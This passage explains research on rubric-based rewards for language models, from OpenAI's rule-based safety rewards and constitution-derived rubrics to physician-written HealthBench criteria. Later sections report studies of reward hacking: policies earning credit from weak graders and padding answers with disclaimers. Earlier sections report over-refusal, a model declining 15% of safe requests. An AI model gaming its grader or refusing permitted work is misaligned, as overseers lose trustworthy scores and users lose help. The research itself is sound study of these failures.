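A grader can recognise a judgmental tone in wording that nobody listed, but only if the grader is capable enough. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand for each proposition, then used the labels to improve the grader's instructions and to measure the accuracy of graders of four sizes.

| Grader | Computing power used to train it, relative to the largest | Average accuracy on propositions | Safe requests: comparisons in which a worse answer beat the ideal one |
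|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | about 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Small | about 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% |
| Medium | about 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss. It was right about insulting language only 2% of the time, perhaps because it nearly always answered "yes" although few of the responses contained insults. The largest, a model comparable in size to GPT-4, was right about threats 99.6% of the time. Its worst result was 82.9%, on whether a response was complete and accurate. A reader can recognize an apology or a threat from the text alone, but needs to know the subject to judge completeness and accuracy. A grader is therefore likely to be less reliable on the criteria for which a designer would most want an expert.

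The rankings were more accurate than the individual judgements. The medium grader got a quarter of the propositions wrong but misplaced the ideal answer in only about one comparison in twenty. Fitting probably explains part of this, since it can reduce the weight of an unreliable feature or even reverse its sign, whereas with hand-set weights the grader's answers would have been treated as correct. The medium grader was right only 10% of the time about whether a refusal contained additional content, but reversing a yes-or-no judgement that is wrong 90% of the time makes it right 90% of the time.

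When the researchers trained models with these graders, better graders led to fewer refusals of safe requests, while safety stayed about the same. (How training exploits a grader's remaining errors is a separate problem.)

### The comparison with human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large language model. One learned only from helpfulness data. Another also learned from safety data, for which annotators with months of experience of similar work had rated answers from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based reward. The researchers measured safety as the percentage of answers without disallowed content, $S$, and usefulness as the percentage of safe requests that the model did not refuse, $U$. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either one is low:

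$$F_1 = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

| Training | Safe answers (human evaluation) | Safe requests not refused (human evaluation) | F1, human evaluation | F1, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The model trained on human safety data refused 15% of safe requests, five times as many as the rule-based model. For example, it declined to discuss stealing a base in baseball.

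The automated scores used new prompts and left out the fitted weights, but they relied on the same propositions as the reward, so a consistent mistake by the grader could have improved both the reward and the score. The human evaluation is better evidence. Researchers on the team judged answers to 283 safe requests and 70 they thought the model should refuse, without knowing which model had written each answer. They ranked the rule-based model and the human-data model in the same order as the automated scores had, with a wider gap between them. However, these evaluators knew the guidelines extremely well and judged by them, so they could catch the grader's mistakes but were less likely to notice a mistake in the guidelines.

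F1 also weights safety and usefulness equally, and that weighting is itself set by hand. The model with no safety training had a higher F1 than the one trained on human safety data. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the rule-based model produced disallowed content about 4% of the time and the human-data model 0.2%. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, put the figures at 4.8% and 1.2%. A developer who considered one harmful answer much worse than one needless refusal could reasonably have chosen the human-data model.

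That model's caution came partly from an omission in the instructions. Its first version refused every safe request in the test, because only a third of the safe prompts in its data had an example of a refusal with a low rating. The researchers had asked annotators for varied answers but hadn't said how many should be refusals. They corrected the data with about 50 prepared refusals and used the retrained model in the comparison. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap further, so the result is stronger evidence about this set of labels than about human feedback in general. It does show that OpenAI still had to write rules when learning from preferences. The researchers wrote them for the annotators, then had to find out from the trained model what the annotators' data lacked. With rule-based rewards, the grader penalises a needless refusal directly whenever the model produces one.

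Sensible proportions for the weights were fairly easy to choose by hand, but the overall scale was harder. In a test on a medium-sized model, the researchers gave the five classes evenly spaced weights from 1 to −1, and in a second run multiplied them by ten. The F1 scores were 93.1 and 92.9, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights. MYCIN's treatments had also changed little when Clancey and Cooper rounded its numbers. But only 3% of hard refusals had the ideal style with the small weights, against 68% with the large ones and 77% with the fitted ones. The small weights probably could not outweigh the helpfulness score on questions of style.

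The result depended on the prompts as well as the reward. Soft refusals had poor style at first, but they improved when the researchers showed the model more prompts that called for them and left the reward unchanged.

### The decisions made before the reward

Updating a rule-based reward is simpler than updating human labels. After someone changes a rule or the grader's instructions, the program grades the data again and refits the weights, so annotators don't have to relabel the data. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels also made the resulting policy safer. However, the policy still needs retraining after each change, and Mu and colleagues' experiments did not test maintaining the rules over several years.

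The method leaves out the hardest part of elicitation, which a knowledge engineer would recognise as most of the job. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already deliberated and agreed on what counts as an unsafe request and how a model should respond, and they put the design of these guidelines outside the scope of their work. For the experiments they wrote a simplified example covering four areas. Designing such guidelines also differs somewhat from the work of MYCIN's builders, because no specialist knows how much a chatbot should tell a stranger about explosives, so an organisation has to decide.

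A person or program must also decide which guideline applies to each request before the reward can score a response. The researchers used automatic labels, and people agreed with 85% of those that called for compliance. In many of the remaining cases, the reward may have encouraged the model to help with requests that a person would have had it refuse. Accurate propositions and well-fitted weights can't correct a wrong label, because the reward uses them to measure how well the answer matches the assigned kind of response.

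With GPT-5, OpenAI changed the kinds of response themselves. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the new approach, which aims to give as much help as safety allows instead of sorting requests mainly into ones to answer and ones to refuse. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a holiday display or someone building explosives. Under the 2024 rules, an ideal hard refusal contained only a brief refusal, so if the request fell into that category, a careful answer with some safe general information would have lost points for the addition. To adopt the new approach, designers would have had to rewrite the propositions and rankings, because refitting the weights to the old ones would only have enforced the old decision more exactly.

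Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to more subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, where explicit rules are hard to write. They suggested using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, and leaving qualities like coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences.

### 329 criteria from a constitution

Two years later, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to cover far more of a model's behaviour in *From Constitutions to Control*. They started from Anthropic's published constitution, a long document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They had a version of Claude divide it into criteria, each with a definition, a scale, a source passage and notes for the grader. Language models also did most of the repeated revisions, which split criteria that mixed two behaviours and removed ones that no grader could judge from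 the available information. The final rubric had 329 items.

This knowledge was already in writing, so nobody had to interview an expert. Some items still needed more than a definition. The item on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) first looked for features such as praise, but praise may be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model and checks whether the model's judgement has changed.

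To fit the weights, Gaebler and colleagues had three smaller language models read the constitution and rank sets of answers by how well they followed it. They used a formula that turns rewards into the chance that an answer comes first:

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_n}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the weighted sum of the answer's scores on the rubric. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the answer with reward 2 has a 67% chance of being ranked first. The formula is then applied again to the remaining answers. The program finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. With two answers, the formula is the one that ordinary reward models use for preferences.

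Only 89 of the 329 items received a weight. The others hardly varied among the answers in the experiments, so the rankings contained little information about how much they should count. Some of MYCIN's rules also never succeeded on any test case, but a sound rule still works when a case it covers comes up. An item without a weight contributes nothing unless a person sets the weight by hand, even if it describes serious behaviour, so fitting is least useful for rare harms.

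In the reward for Google's Gemma, one of the three models, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, presumably because the rankings had favoured sycophantic answers. A more sycophantic answer therefore received a higher reward, although the constitution explicitly advises against sycophancy. Because sycophancy was a separate item, the researchers could see the error and turn the weight into a penalty. All three trained models then changed their ratings of a text much less when a user claimed to like or dislike it, including for kinds of text not used in training. An ordinary reward model might have learned the same preference without any single weight in which the researchers could see it. The researchers also tried requiring every desirable behaviour to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable one zero or less, with similar results. People can usually say whether a behaviour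 is good or bad even if they can't say how much it matters, so it makes sense for them to choose the sign of each weight and leave its size to the fitting.

A limited list of features can be an advantage. When Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models they trained, while the rubric-based reward passed on little of it. One rubric item measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but no item measured which of them an answer favoured, so the fitted weights could not directly reward the stereotype.

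Changing one weight mostly affected the intended behaviour. Shifting the weights on political arguments changed the models' political lean and had little effect on how harmful their answers were. But raising the weights on helpfulness made answers to dangerous requests both more helpful and more harmful. The two aims inherently conflict for such requests, and separate weights only let a designer choose the trade-off.

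These results come from weaker training than OpenAI used. Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set for each prompt and trained the model to imitate it. The model never tried new answers to get a higher reward, so it had little opportunity to find gaps in the rubric. They left open whether stronger training would lead to reward hacking, and warned that the rubric doesn't directly control behaviours it omits, which might change in unintended ways.

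### Fewer rules about style

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has moved in the other direction on at least one subject. One reason *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives for writing detailed guidance is that weaker models could not always work out the right behaviour from general principles. An earlier version of the Model Spec advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. Rules of this kind become unnecessary as models improve. This was rarely true of an expert system's rules, because its inference program did not learn the subject.

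Other rules settle what OpenAI called value-laden decisions. OpenAI argued that intelligence alone cannot tell a model which trade-offs to make. People also need a written text to argue about those decisions and to check whether a model follows them. Keeping the text current takes continual work. Dozens of people had contributed to it, and OpenAI revised it in response to new products, public feedback and changes in safety rules.

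On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions do not cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision retired most of the detailed guidance on style, and that models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. It kept firmer defaults, such as approaching questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a point of view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people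 need protection.

The Model Spec is not a reward function, and OpenAI had described it as separate from the methods that produce its models' behaviour. Its revision therefore does not show that OpenAI stopped using detailed criteria in training. The company was also still looking for training methods that would teach the new values, and acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the text. The revision suggests what OpenAI thinks it no longer needs to specify publicly, but does not yet show how well judgement works in place of the old rules.

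Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the new one added several pages on how a model should use what it knows about a user. He considered it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice, and still made up of principles and rules for action. He objected to calling all the deleted material style, since it included sections on loving humanity and being curious. His main criticism was that many of the new examples had answers that were obvious for several reasons at once, so they did not show a model or a reader what OpenAI wanted in a difficult case.

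## Rubrics written by experts as rewards

OpenAI could use its 21 propositions to judge any refusal, but a list that short can't cover what makes a good answer to every medical or legal question. AI developers therefore pay specialists to write criteria for one prompt at a time. The best-known collection is HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025 and that other researchers have also used for training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and Chen, 2026) counts 48,562 physician-written criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each.

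### From recruitment to review

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data. For their own collection, ComplexConstraints, specialists in several fields wrote about 1,000 prompts based on professional work, such as scheduling or editing a document. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria. A specialist drafted the prompt and a reference answer, which guided the writing of the criteria. A second specialist reviewed the result, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Surge AI also tested prompts on a leading model to check that they were hard enough.

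Specialists can also correct criteria that someone else drafted. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, a researcher drafts the criteria and physicians mark each one "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". This review was still under way in November 2026. If a physician leaves only a comment, the researcher turns it into wording for the physician to confirm, which is what a knowledge engineer used to do. A program also gives the grader an empty answer, which must fail every criterion. "Does not recommend aspirin" would fail this check, because an empty answer meets it.

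Some rubrics are written by non-specialists. Auriel, in *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, complains that an engineer or contractor often reads about a field for an afternoon and then writes the standard for it. Such a rubric for a legal contract might check that the expected sections are present but miss what a senior lawyer would ask, such as whether the clause limiting liability would hold up and whether the contract names the right state's law. This is one practitioner's impression, not a count, but it describes a risk that can be overlooked when a rubric is called "expert".

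Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that expert rubrics cost more than the alternatives. Millidge's figure of billions of dollars for expert data covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show what a single rubric costs. If each HealthBench criterion took ten minutes to write and check, which is only a guess, the whole collection would have taken about 8,100 hours, or roughly four person-years. PUFF took less than 50 hours of its expert's time, though it covered a much narrower subject.

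### How far physicians agree

OpenAI also had physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that many HealthBench conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 resulting verdicts. Nearly every pairing of a criterion with an answer had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairings. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people answering at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin.

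Differences between physicians in overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate these two sources because no physician graded the same case twice.

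One cause of disagreement was missing or ambiguous information in the conversation, which a prompt writer can change. Physicians split on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Adding the missing details to a prompt should therefore help somewhat, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

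The specialists who evaluated MYCIN disagreed about treatment. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed, even though they only had to say whether an answer met a written criterion, so writing the standard down had not removed the need for judgement. Their disagreement limits how well anyone can check a grader. As a grader, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. A grader's measured agreement also depends slightly on which physicians it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, had one group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, and another of 45, mostly more senior. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its automatic grader scored 0.78 with one group and 0.74 with the other.

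### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, another seller of training data, made the most direct comparison of rubrics with simpler scoring. In their main experiments, language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. The simplest alternative was a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Relative to that alternative, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

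A smaller experiment included rubrics that physicians had written. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grader rates it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
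| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics came from the same collection as the test, which should have favoured them, yet they did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. Expert answers seem to have been more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy. A specialist who can write a good answer but can't say what makes it good may therefore still be able to supply most of what a rubric needs.

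A model that writes rubrics can also miss what a specialist would notice. One science prompt in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how "immulcifiers", a nonexistent substance and presumably a mistake for emulsifiers, affect solubility. The generated rubric still gives 4 points, close to the maximum of 5, for explaining how immulcifiers work. Mehta and colleagues also cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that model-written rubrics were about 27 points less accurate than human-written ones with the same grader. Gunjal and colleagues saw no such gap, possibly because their best rubrics were based on reference answers.

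The weights given to criteria mattered little in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. When they removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the criteria about pitfalls did not change the score. The researchers suggested that models are poor at writing such criteria because anticipating likely mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. If so, specialists are most useful for identifying those mistakes and least useful for weighting the criteria.

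ComplexConstraints tested expert-written rubrics as rewards for following complicated instructions. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 of the prompts, using the share of criteria met as the reward. On prompts held back from training, that share rose 15.5 points, from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model with 235 billion parameters scored 73.9% without this training. The result comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's abstract also reports a gain of 12.2 points for the larger model, but the results table gives only its score without training.

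The small model also improved on tests with other prompts. It gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, which Mehta and colleagues describe as independently designed. However, Surge AI says on its website that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF. The gain of 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, a public test of longer conversations, is therefore better evidence. The training prompts were all single messages, yet the model became much better at following instructions from earlier in a conversation.

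These gains are good evidence that a detailed rubric works as a reward, but weaker evidence that an expert has to write it, because Mehta and colleagues did not train a second model on the same prompts with rubrics written by non-experts. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the result.

### What experts leave out

Surge AI gives its specialists rules for writing criteria, and each rule seems to address a mistake they tend to make without it. Under one rule, specialists first read several model answers and then restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for classes to improve their Spanish and mentions reading economics articles in Spanish. A rubric based on the request alone might reward beginners' vocabulary lists. A good teacher would never recommend such lists to this person, but might not think to write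 down that the answer should suit an advanced learner.

Another rule is that specialists should not divide a requirement too finely. The chord C7 consists of the notes C, E, G and B flat. With one criterion per note, an answer of C, E, G and B would earn 75%, although it names a different chord and a music teacher would mark it wrong. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as having mutually independent criteria. A grader can check the four notes independently, but the value of each note to the user depends on the others. A sum of points cannot express this dependence, so interaction between criteria can be a problem within a single rubric.

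Specialists also have to test their wording on the grader. In one case, a criterion said that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the grader marked "his heart" as a violation. The criterion had to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, which a poet would have taken for granted. The specialist then changes the reference answer so that it should get the opposite verdict, and checks that it does.

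Another rule separates ordinary requirements from bonuses and from penalties for errors the user might not notice. Surge AI treated every criterion as a requirement when it trained the small model, so the 15.5 points do not measure the value of this distinction. Mehta and colleagues also did not establish which of the other rules had helped. The rules are indirect evidence about elicitation, but they fit Compton and Jansen's view that experts leave out whatever the situation makes obvious.

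### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) helped make it common advice to read answers before writing criteria. The study gave nine people who built software with language models up to 40 minutes to design automatic checks for GPT-3.5's outputs. The model had picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Participants chose or wrote criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, while a program searched for checks that matched their marks.

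Participants changed their criteria as they graded, redefining some and adding others. The researchers called this criteria drift. One participant who graded before choosing criteria found rules that the instructions to the model had not mentioned. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand.

This makes it harder to check a rubric against a person's grades, since the first and last grades may reflect different standards. The study was small, and the participants were software practitioners, not specialists in a field such as medicine. But the task was easy, and people probably change their standards more on harder ones.

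*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with specialists in nutrition and mathematics teaching, lay people who had sought such specialists' help, and five language models. Each group wrote criteria from the prompt alone and again after reading answers. The criteria changed here too, but the specialists often wrote their factual criteria, such as ones meant to prevent misconceptions, before seeing any answers. Lay people cared more about whether an answer was usable, and the models' criteria were mostly about whether it followed the instructions.

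After reading the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about their contents. Szymanski and colleagues warned that relying on language models at this stage could fit the criteria to flawed answers, so drift does not always improve a rubric. Someone who reads five answers that all omit the same warning may write careful criteria but none about the warning. Writing criteria both before and after reading answers would guard against this better than Surge AI's rule of reading first. Training also changes which mistakes a model makes, so some developers revise rubrics during training.

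### Making a hundred judgements go further

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at Vanguard, an investment company, wanted to train a model that rewrites users' questions so that a search program finds better documents. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, they asked experts to grade first, then derived the rubric from the experts' explanations.

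Experts graded about 100 pairs of a question and its rewritten version from 0 to 2, according to whether the documents found answered the question. They also explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, and a grader scores every new rewrite from 0 to 2 on each:

$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.35\,\frac{s_1}{2} + 0.25\,\frac{s_2}{2} + 0.25\,\frac{s_3}{2} + 0.15\,\frac{s_4}{2}$$

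Here $s_1$ is the score for keeping the user's meaning, $s_2$ for keeping important names and numbers, $s_3$ for being specific and $s_4$ for being well formed. A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 gets 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The full reward combines this score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

Before training, the researchers checked that the rubric ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had. They had kept the experts' grades out of the rubric, but the check used the same 100 or so pairs that the explanations came from. The check could reveal a badly worded criterion but was less likely to reveal a missing one.

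| Method | Answer among the first three results |
|---|---|
| Leave the question unchanged | 71.9% |
| Train on hit or miss | 68.0% |
| Train on a graded search measure | 71.9% |
| Train on the graded measure and expert rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The rubric improved results by about 6 points over the hit-or-miss reward, but by only about 2 points over the unchanged question, because the hit-or-miss reward had made searches worse. Results were almost the same whether the rubric had 15%, 30% or 45% of the total weight. Two language models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric than without it.

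Bansal and colleagues designed the method for fields such as finance, where nobody has a list of right answers. They tested it on general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the automatic part of the reward checked whether the search results contained those answers. The test therefore does not show how well a hundred expert judgements would work without that check.

Four criteria were enough for 79,000 training questions because rewriting a search query is much the same task each time. Medical advice varies more from one question to the next. Gunjal and colleagues found that using one general list of criteria for every medical or science prompt worked less well than using rubrics for individual prompts, because the general list left out what each question required.

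### One rubric for one prompt

A rule in XCON applied to every later order that met its conditions, whereas most rubric criteria apply to a single prompt. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria, 35,028 each belonged to a single conversation, and the other 6,152 were shared.

This separation removes much of the interaction that troubled XCON's maintainers. Changing the rubric for one prompt doesn't affect the scores on other prompts, so a reviewer needs to read only that prompt and its criteria. Many specialists can work at once without knowing what the others have written. Cyc's larger teams produced less partly because their work had to fit together.

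Rubrics still interact to some extent, because the same policy learns from all of them. If one physician rewards a full list of possible diagnoses and another penalises answers that might alarm the patient, training rewards conflicting behaviour. Neither rubric is wrong on its own, so someone reviewing them one at a time would not see the conflict.

Separate rubrics also repeat knowledge, as ripple-down rules did. If the recommended dose of a common drug changes, someone has to find and correct every rubric that mentions it, whereas an expert system might have needed one new rule.

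The larger difference is who decides how far a piece of knowledge applies. Compton's pathologists had to choose how general to make each exception. *ValiAssist* (2026) found that programming instructors had trouble with a similar choice when they corrected a language model's feedback to students. They could not tell whether a criterion would work beyond the current case, and hesitated to apply it widely. A specialist who writes a rubric for one prompt avoids this decision. In the rubric for a baby's fever, the specialist doesn't have to specify what changes for a three-year-old, because the model has to work that out.

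Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that models can do this, at least for following instructions, since training on 900 prompts improved performance on new ones. A knowledge engineer could see where a rule applied by reading its conditions, but finding out what a model has learned from a rubric requires testing the model on more prompts, and specialists may have to write the criteria for those too.

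Prompts also lose their training value as models improve, because a model learns nothing more from a prompt once all its answers meet every criterion. Mehta and colleagues wanted prompts that the best models seldom answered perfectly. They give the highest rate of perfect answers as 16.6% in one passage and 40.4% in another. Surge AI later reported a score of 45.5% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Specialists therefore have to keep writing harder prompts, even in subjects where the facts have not changed.

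## What training does to an incomplete rubric

Gunjal and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues measured most of their gains with rubrics, so they could not fully distinguish better answers from answers that were only better at satisfying a rubric. Training can widen that difference, and not only in coding tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly through actions the designers had not intended. Every model they tested exploited the scoring at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings.

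### Separating the grader's errors from the rubric's gaps

An answer can earn undeserved points because the grader misjudges a criterion, or because the rubric has no criterion that covers the answer's flaw. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two causes. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers.

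In each subject, one copy of the model was trained with a weak, cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but never supplied the reward. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

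To find grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training grader's judgments with the panel's on the same answers and criteria. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the panel models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. If the panel preferred the trained model's answers only when using the rubric, the rubric was probably missing something important.

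### Credit for criteria the answer did not meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the training grader had newly marked as met. Their exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t} J_{k,t}}{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_{k,t}$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at check $t$ but not at the previous check, and $J_{k,t}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the estimate low.

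| Subject | Weak grader, first check to last | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The weak grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. The 39% rate can be so much higher because it leaves out criteria the model was already meeting and covers only verdicts that have just changed. A grader that is inconsistent on doubtful cases will produce many such changes by chance. Chance could also explain part of the rise to 65%, because accidental changes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. It can't easily explain why the weak grader's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

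HealthBench, which was not part of the training, showed a similar pattern. The original model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak grader raised the score to 29.3% at step 200, but it slipped to 27.7% by step 450. Training with the strong grader raised it to 31.9%, and it ended at 31.6%. Because the weak grader's final score was still higher than the original model's, a developer who compared only the first and last scores would have missed the decline.

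Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause and found three kinds of error, each responsible for roughly a third of the cases:

- **Partial credit.** The criterion made several demands and the grader settled for some of them. In one case, the answer had to explain at least three separate items, but the grader accepted several relevant examples without checking for the explanations.
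- **Credit for what the answer only implied.** One answer made a recommendation without saying why it was necessary, as the criterion required, and still got the points.
- **Loose matching.** The grader accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic. In a rubric about a baby's fever, this would mean crediting "explains correctly how the dose depends on body weight" because the answer mentioned doses.

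The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues took this as a sign that the errors come from grading against rubrics in general, not from one model's blind spots. However, GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the explanations they sorted, so the proportions partly reflect how one model describes mistakes. Splitting a criterion with two requirements should prevent some of the partial credit, though Surge AI's C7 chord example showed that a specialist can also split too finely.

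The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all five models with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria, using a 100-point measure of agreement called macro-F1. The panel models scored from 79.7 to 80.9, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak grader 76.3. By this measure the strong grader was as good as the models checking it, so some of the 15 to 21% may be cases in which the panel was wrong. The experts had judged answers by older models that had not trained against either grader, so the test may also understate how badly the weak grader did once a policy had trained against it.

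### A warning sign that needs no second grader

Asking three leading models to check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

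Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability the policy gives to each token. The difference $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Under the weak grader, $\Delta$ stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training grader's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not show that the panel's scores had peaked.

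This measurement also showed that the policy learned little of the rubric. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel scored the original model's answers at 0.25, or 0.75 when the model could read the criteria before answering. Without the rubric, the trained model never scored above 0.38. The original model could therefore already satisfy most of the criteria, and mainly lacked the ability to tell which ones a question called for. A specialist makes that judgement by reading the question, and training on 12,500 rubrics taught the model only a small part of it.

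### Faults that no criterion mentions

With the strong grader, grader error was much smaller, but the trained model's answers still had serious faults. On medical prompts, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time. The same three models, judging without the rubric, preferred the original 78.4% of the time. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
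|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It covered more, and it also contained more false statements.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected a problem with the balance of the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or clear language, had 90.2% of the weight. Those that punish errors or unwanted material had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A sentence advising the reader to see a doctor is easy to add to any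 answer, and the judges' safety rating did not rise.

One rubric from the same collection, reproduced in full in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), shows the incentive clearly. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two of the 16 criteria require a brief answer that stays on the age range. A good one-sentence answer would fail most of the other 14, which require content, including a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

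The imbalance comes partly from careless rubric writing, but faults are also harder to list than merits. A physician can list the few things that a parent with a feverish baby needs to know, but an answer could include any number of harmful or useless statements, and few of them come to mind until someone has made them. A grader's common sense does not make up for these omissions, because it affects the reward only where a criterion requires it.

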